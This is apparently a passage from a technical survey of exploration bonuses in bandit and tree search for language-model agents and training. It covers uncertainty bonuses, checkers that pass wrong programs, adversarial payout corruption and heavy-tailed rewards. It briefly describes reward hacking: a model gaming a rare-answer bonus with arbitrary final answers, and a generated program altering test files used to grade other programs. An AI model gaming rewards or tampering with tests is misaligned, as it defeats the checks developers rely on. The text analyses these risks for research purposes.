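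| Visits to A | Mean of A, checked | Score of A, checked | Mean of A, frozen | Score of A, frozen | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 3.09 | 0.90 | 3.09 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 2.03 | 0.90 | 2.48 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 1.37 | 0.90 | 2.05 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.86 | 1.14 |

The bonus shrinks equally fast in both searches, but A's average falls only in the first. B takes the lead there after the fifth failure. In the second search, A is still ahead by 0.72.

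A branch with a true success rate of 0.9 would fail all five independent completions only once in 100,000 times, so the checks are strong evidence against the reward model's score. They are weaker evidence that A is worse than B, since a branch with a success rate of 0.4 would fail all five about 8% of the time. UCB1 allows for this by testing A again soon.

### Uncertainty that only real outcomes reduce

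An agent that plans with trained networks makes two kinds of visit. In a simulated visit, the networks predict what would happen, while in a real one the environment returns an actual reward. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use a separate bonus for each. Their search selects the child with the highest value of

average value + β × average standard deviation + C √(2 ln N / n)

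The last term is the usual UCT bonus, which shrinks as simulated visits increase. The middle term accounts for the networks' epistemic uncertainty, which only real data reduce.

The search carries this uncertainty up the tree together with the value. It estimates the variance of the predicted value at a new leaf, then adds the variance of each predicted reward on the way back to the root. If later rewards are not discounted, a leaf variance of 0.05 and reward variances of 0.01 and 0.03 add up to 0.09, a standard deviation of 0.3. Adding variances assumes that the errors at different steps are independent. When they may not be, Oren and colleagues suggest adding the standard deviations instead, which gives about 0.50.

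If ten simulated visits each have a standard deviation of 0.3, the node's uncertainty is still 0.3. Ten independent measurements would reduce it to about 0.09, but the same networks produced all ten values, so the errors may not cancel.

Oren and colleagues prove that adding 1/√δ standard deviations gives an upper bound on the value of the best policy with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, that is about 4.5 standard deviations. The proof assumes the learned rewards are right on average, which is reasonable if they are averages of rewards the agent actually received.

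The experiments used agents based on AlphaZero and MuZero, not language models. In one task, an agent had to write a program in Subleq, a language with a single instruction, and got a reward of 1 only if the program passed a set of test cases. The harder of the two programs has a known solution of six numbers, each with 16 possible values, which gives about 17 million candidates of that length. The agents with the uncertainty bonus found a correct program in far fewer samples than ordinary AlphaZero.

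One version measured familiarity by counting visits to each exact state, including the program text. The other counted visits to each combination of the program's input and output, so two programs with the same effect counted as the same. The second version succeeded much earlier because it directed the search towards changes that affected the output.

A second task, Deep Sea, tests whether an agent can find one distant reward at the corner of a grid when every step towards it carries a small penalty. Oren and colleagues compared their method with an equivalent agent that used uncertainty estimates but did not carry them through the search. When the agents also had to learn what each move does, only two of the comparison agent's five runs solved a grid of size 40, and none solved size 50. The full method needed far fewer attempts.

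The bonus guided only the collection of experience. To choose actions in evaluation, the agents went back to average values without it.

### Agents that learn from their actions

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OLIVIA*, apply the same idea to a language-model agent that chooses among software tools. The language model stays frozen, and a small separate layer learns which tool to use. Its input is u, the model's internal representation of the task and the steps so far. For each tool it computes

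θᵀu + α √(uᵀA⁻¹u)

The first part is the predicted reward, and the second is the bonus. The matrix A starts as the identity, and each use of the tool adds uuᵀ to it. The vector b starts as the embedding of the tool's name, and each correct use adds u to it. The weights θ are A⁻¹b.

The bonus has the same form as the embedding formula for a reward model's uncertainty, but here each checked action adds data. Suppose u has length 1 and the agent has used the tool n times in the same situation, wrongly each time. The predicted reward is then the initial prediction divided by n + 1, and the bonus is α/√(n + 1). An initial prediction of 0.9 falls to 0.15 after five failures, as in the example with branch A.

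The tests used four tool-use benchmarks and two language models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters. OLIVIA had the highest F1 score in seven of the eight pairings of benchmark and model. F1 combines the share of the agent's chosen tools that are right with the share of the right tools that it chooses. With the smaller model on BFCL, a benchmark of function calls, OLIVIA scored 0.366, compared with 0.272 for an ordinary agent and 0.307 for an agent that kept written notes on its past attempts.

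OLIVIA's feedback came from the benchmarks' lists of correct tools, so the agent learned after every step whether its choice was right. A deployed agent would need another source of feedback, and often learns only whether the whole task succeeded. In simulations, the learner chose the best action 98% of the time with feedback after each step, compared with 36% with feedback only at the end.

Feedback can also help a language model without changing its weights. *Reason for Future, Act for Now* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) stores each observed outcome in the model's prompt. The model predicts what different plans would lead to, the agent takes the first step of the best plan, and the model plans again with the new outcome in its prompt. In noughts and crosses, a GPT-4 agent using this method played second against ordinary GPT-4. It won 10% of games at first and all of them after seven rounds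 of learning.

Liu and colleagues also analyse a version with an optimism bonus based on information gain, which is how much an outcome is expected to reduce uncertainty about the environment. They prove that its regret grows roughly as √T. The theorem assumes that the model updates its predictions exactly by Bayes' rule, and relaxing this assumption adds an error term to the bound. The experiments used the basic method without the bonus.

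### Dividing a budget among questions

If a search can check final answers perfectly, it can return any answer that passes, so the remaining problem is to find one with little compute. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2025) treats questions as the arms of a bandit, where each pull generates one more answer to a question. In each round, the basic method generates another answer to every question that doesn't yet have a passing one.

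Closing each question once it is solved can save many attempts when some questions are much harder than others. Suppose 100 questions have success rates of 1%, 2%, and so on up to 100%. Solving them all this way takes about 519 attempts on average. Giving every question the 100 attempts that the hardest one needs on average would take 10,000. Zuo and Zhu prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can do much better than closing solved questions.

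They also tried a version that picks the open question with the highest value of

average score + λ / √(number of attempts)

With an exact checker, the upper-confidence bonus made no difference. An unsolved question has had only failures, so its average reward is 0, and the rule picks the question with the fewest attempts. The gain comes entirely from stopping attempts on questions once they are solved.

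On LiveCodeBench, with an average of four attempts per question, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 84.7% of the problems when the method divided the attempts among questions, and 73.4% when each question got the same number. The model had to predict what a given piece of code returns, which a checker can find by running the code. The experiment measures how well the method divides the attempts, but on a task that doesn't require a language model.

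For mathematics, a process reward model (PRM) replaced the exact checker, and the method closed a question once an answer scored 1.0. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and an average of 32 attempts on MATH-500, accuracy rose from 49.5% to 52.6%. The system generated at least one correct answer for 71.5% of the questions, so for about 19% it had a correct answer but returned a wrong one. When the PRM scores a wrong answer at 1.0, the method closes the question and never corrects the mistake.

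### A bonus for rare answers in training

Developers can also use checked answers to change the language model itself. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the model writes several solutions, a checker grades the final answers, and training makes the better solutions more likely. The model then tends to concentrate on a few answers, even on problems it has not yet solved. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counter this by adding a bonus to the training signal:

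min(1, 1/√N)

where N is the number of times the model has already given that final answer to that question. Counting whole solutions would be hopeless because almost every one is new, but the models they studied gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average.

A model could get this bonus by reasoning as before and then writing an arbitrary new answer on the last line. To prevent this, training excludes the final answer from the update, so the bonus can change only the reasoning that leads to that answer.

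The plain bonus helped the models solve more training problems but did not reliably improve test results. At the best point in training, single-attempt accuracy rose in one of four combinations of model and training set and fell slightly in the other three. Song, Kempe and Munos suggest this is because the bonus still rewards repeating an answer that has failed. A slot machine needs many pulls because its payouts vary, but the grade for a given answer never changes, so repeating the answer gives no new information about whether it is right.

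Subtracting a constant from the bonus gave better results. With a constant of 0.5, the model gets a positive signal for an answer it has given fewer than four times and a negative one for an answer it has given more than four times. If every answer in a batch is correct, training applies no bonus. This version raised single-attempt accuracy by 1.0 to 2.5 points in all four combinations.

Another version does not use the history and instead penalises answers that are repeated within the same batch. It preserved more variety. At the end of training, the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts was 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points higher than with ordinary training.

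### A training bonus that cancels out

A bonus can also drop out of the equations unnoticed. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) reports this problem in methods for learning from human preferences. In each round of these methods, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the language model trains for a high score with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The updated model then writes new answers for people to compare.

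Some researchers had tried to make the reward model optimistic by training it to increase the best result any language model could achieve under the penalty. For one prompt, this bonus equals

β log E_ref[exp(r/β)]

where r is the reward model's score and the average is over the reference model's answers. The language model π that achieves the best result satisfies

r = β log(π/π_ref) + c

where c is the same for every answer to that prompt. Substituting this into the bonus gives

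β log E_ref[(π/π_ref) × exp(c/β)] = c + β log Σ π = c

because the probabilities in π add up to 1. The reward model can therefore increase the bonus only by adding the same amount to every answer's score, which changes neither the comparisons nor the trained language model. The bonus in the theorem for Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search cancels for the same reason.

When some other penalties replace the KL divergence, the bonus does have an effect, but it wrongly favours answers that the reference model already gives often. The earlier methods still work in practice because their code differs from the theory. SELM, for example, measures scores relative to the reference model's typical answers, so the constant c cancels and the remaining term makes those answers less likely.

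Li, Oh and Li propose a family of bonuses that favour answers the reference model rarely gives. Under the KL penalty, models trained with these bonuses had win rates against the original model 1.2 to 2.6 points higher than models trained without a bonus. The bonus that cancels out algebraically gave exactly the same results as no bonus.

In these tests, a learned reward model supplied the new labels instead of people, so the labels could repeat the model's errors. Another experiment used an exact checker on mathematics problems that the original model had not solved in two attempts. The average chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 56.9% to between 61.9% and 62.8%. The bonus measures how rare an answer is rather than how uncertain its reward is, but rare answers are worth trying when the common ones are wrong.

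### When the checker passes wrong answers

New feedback corrects an estimate only if the checker measures what the user wants. A weak set of tests accepts some wrong programs. If a share p of a branch's completions is correct and a share f of the wrong ones passes, and all the correct ones pass, the branch's pass rate is

p + (1 − p) f

If f is the same for every branch, the better branch still has the higher pass rate, but the difference in pass rates is multiplied by 1 − f. With f = 0.3, a search needs about twice as many tests to tell two branches apart.

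The ranking can reverse if f differs between branches. Suppose branch A solves the general problem, while branch B handles the kinds of input the tests happen to include.

| Branch | Correct | Wrong programs that pass | Pass rate | Correct among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 55% | 91% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 64% | 16% |

UCB1 favours B more strongly as the tests accumulate. B gets about 9,000 of the first 10,000 tests, by the approximation used earlier for UCB1. The regret theorem still holds for the pass rate, but the loss in correct programs grows in proportion to the number of tests, as it does for a frozen reward model with the same bias. A search could correct this by running a stricter check on some of the programs that pass.

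### Corrupted and heavy-tailed feedback

A checker that is usually right can still mislead the search if someone interferes with a few results. Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, study an attacker who can change payouts before the gambler sees them and wants the gambler to pull a particular arm. They prove that the attacker can make UCB choose that arm almost every time without knowing the arms' true means, and that the total change to the payouts grows only logarithmically with the number of pulls.

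Suppose two arms pay 1 or 0, with true means of 0.6 and 0.4. An attacker who wants to promote the worse arm changes some of the better arm's 1s to 0s, lowering its apparent mean to 0.2. The worse arm now appears to be ahead by 0.2, and UCB1 pulls the better arm only about 310 times in 10,000. The attacker changes about 124 payouts, and the gambler earns about 1,940 less than by always pulling the better arm. The attacker needs to change few payouts because UCB1 rarely returns to an arm that looks bad.

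In a language-model search, this could happen if a generated program can alter the files used to test other programs, or if outsiders supply the ratings.

Rare extreme results can mislead a search even when nobody interferes. Suppose a search tests two trading programs. Program A earns 0.5 on most days but loses 400 on one day in 1,000, so its true mean is about 0.1. Program B always earns 0.4. After 100 tests of each, there is a 90% chance that A has had no bad day, in which case its average is 0.4 too high. UCB1's bonus is then only 0.33, because its formula assumes rewards between 0 and 1. Scaling the bonus to the full range of payouts would increase it to about 130, and the results of 100 tests would then have almost no effect on the search's choice.

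Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2013), in *Bandits with Heavy Tail*, show that a better estimate of the mean solves part of the problem. One option is to divide the results into groups and take the median of the group averages. If the gambler knows a finite upper limit on the variance, regret again grows only logarithmically. But the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the variance. Program A's variance is about 160, compared with at most 0.25 for rewards between 0 and 1, so the search could need hundreds of times as many tests. If the variance is infinite, the best possible guarantee is weaker.

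Averaging repeated tests of a candidate cannot remove an extreme error that recurs in every test. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study scores that are the sum of a true reward and an independent error. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme true rewards, the candidates with the highest scores are on average no better than a random candidate. If extreme errors are rare enough, selecting more strongly for high scores keeps improving the true reward. The reward models they tested appeared to have extreme errors this rare, but other sources of feedback, such as profits, may not.

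### Too many branches to test

UCB1 learns about each arm separately, so it has to test every one, which is impossible when a search has far more branches than tests. OLIVIA deals with this by applying what it learns in one situation to similar ones, but its formula assumes that the reward is a linear function of the features. When the relationship is only approximately linear, a correct result for one branch can push the estimate for another in the wrong direction.

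Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2020), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model*, analyse how much this can cost. Suppose that a linear function of d features predicts every arm's mean to within ε. For k arms, they prove a regret bound of order

√(dT log k) + εT√d

with an extra logarithmic factor on the second term. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning, while the second grows in proportion to T and never goes away. With 4,096 features and an error of only 0.01, ε√d is 0.64 per pull, most of the range of the reward. The result is a worst-case guarantee, so actual losses may be much smaller. But the paper also explains that in the worst case a search can reduce the loss to about ε only by testing essentially every arm.

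Without any way to generalise, the search depends on luck. Song, Kempe and Munos consider K arms, of which s are the best and the rest are all worse by Δ. If the learner cannot tell in advance which arms are good, its regret is at least a constant times

Δ × min(T, K/s)

If 5 of 1,000 branches are good and the search can test 64, it has a 72% chance of missing all five. Finding the first good branch would take 167 tests on average. An optimism bonus does not help because all untested branches have the same bonus.

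A reward model is useful here even if its scores are too inaccurate for the final choice, because the checker removes overrated branches. If all five good branches are among the 100 with the highest scores, testing those 100 in random order finds the first good one after about 17 tests on average.

For some questions, no branch of the search leads to a correct answer. Zuo and Zhu collected 56 MATH-500 problems that a 1-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 16 attempts, including some it could not solve even in 500. Their basic method did poorly on this set because it kept making attempts at problems the model could not solve.

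A different rule did better by favouring problems on which the model's answers varied more. On problems it could not solve, the model often produced incomplete or badly formatted text, so its answers varied less. This variety measures differences in the language model's output, not doubt about a reward, and it could mislead the search if the model kept repeating one wrong answer to a problem it could solve.
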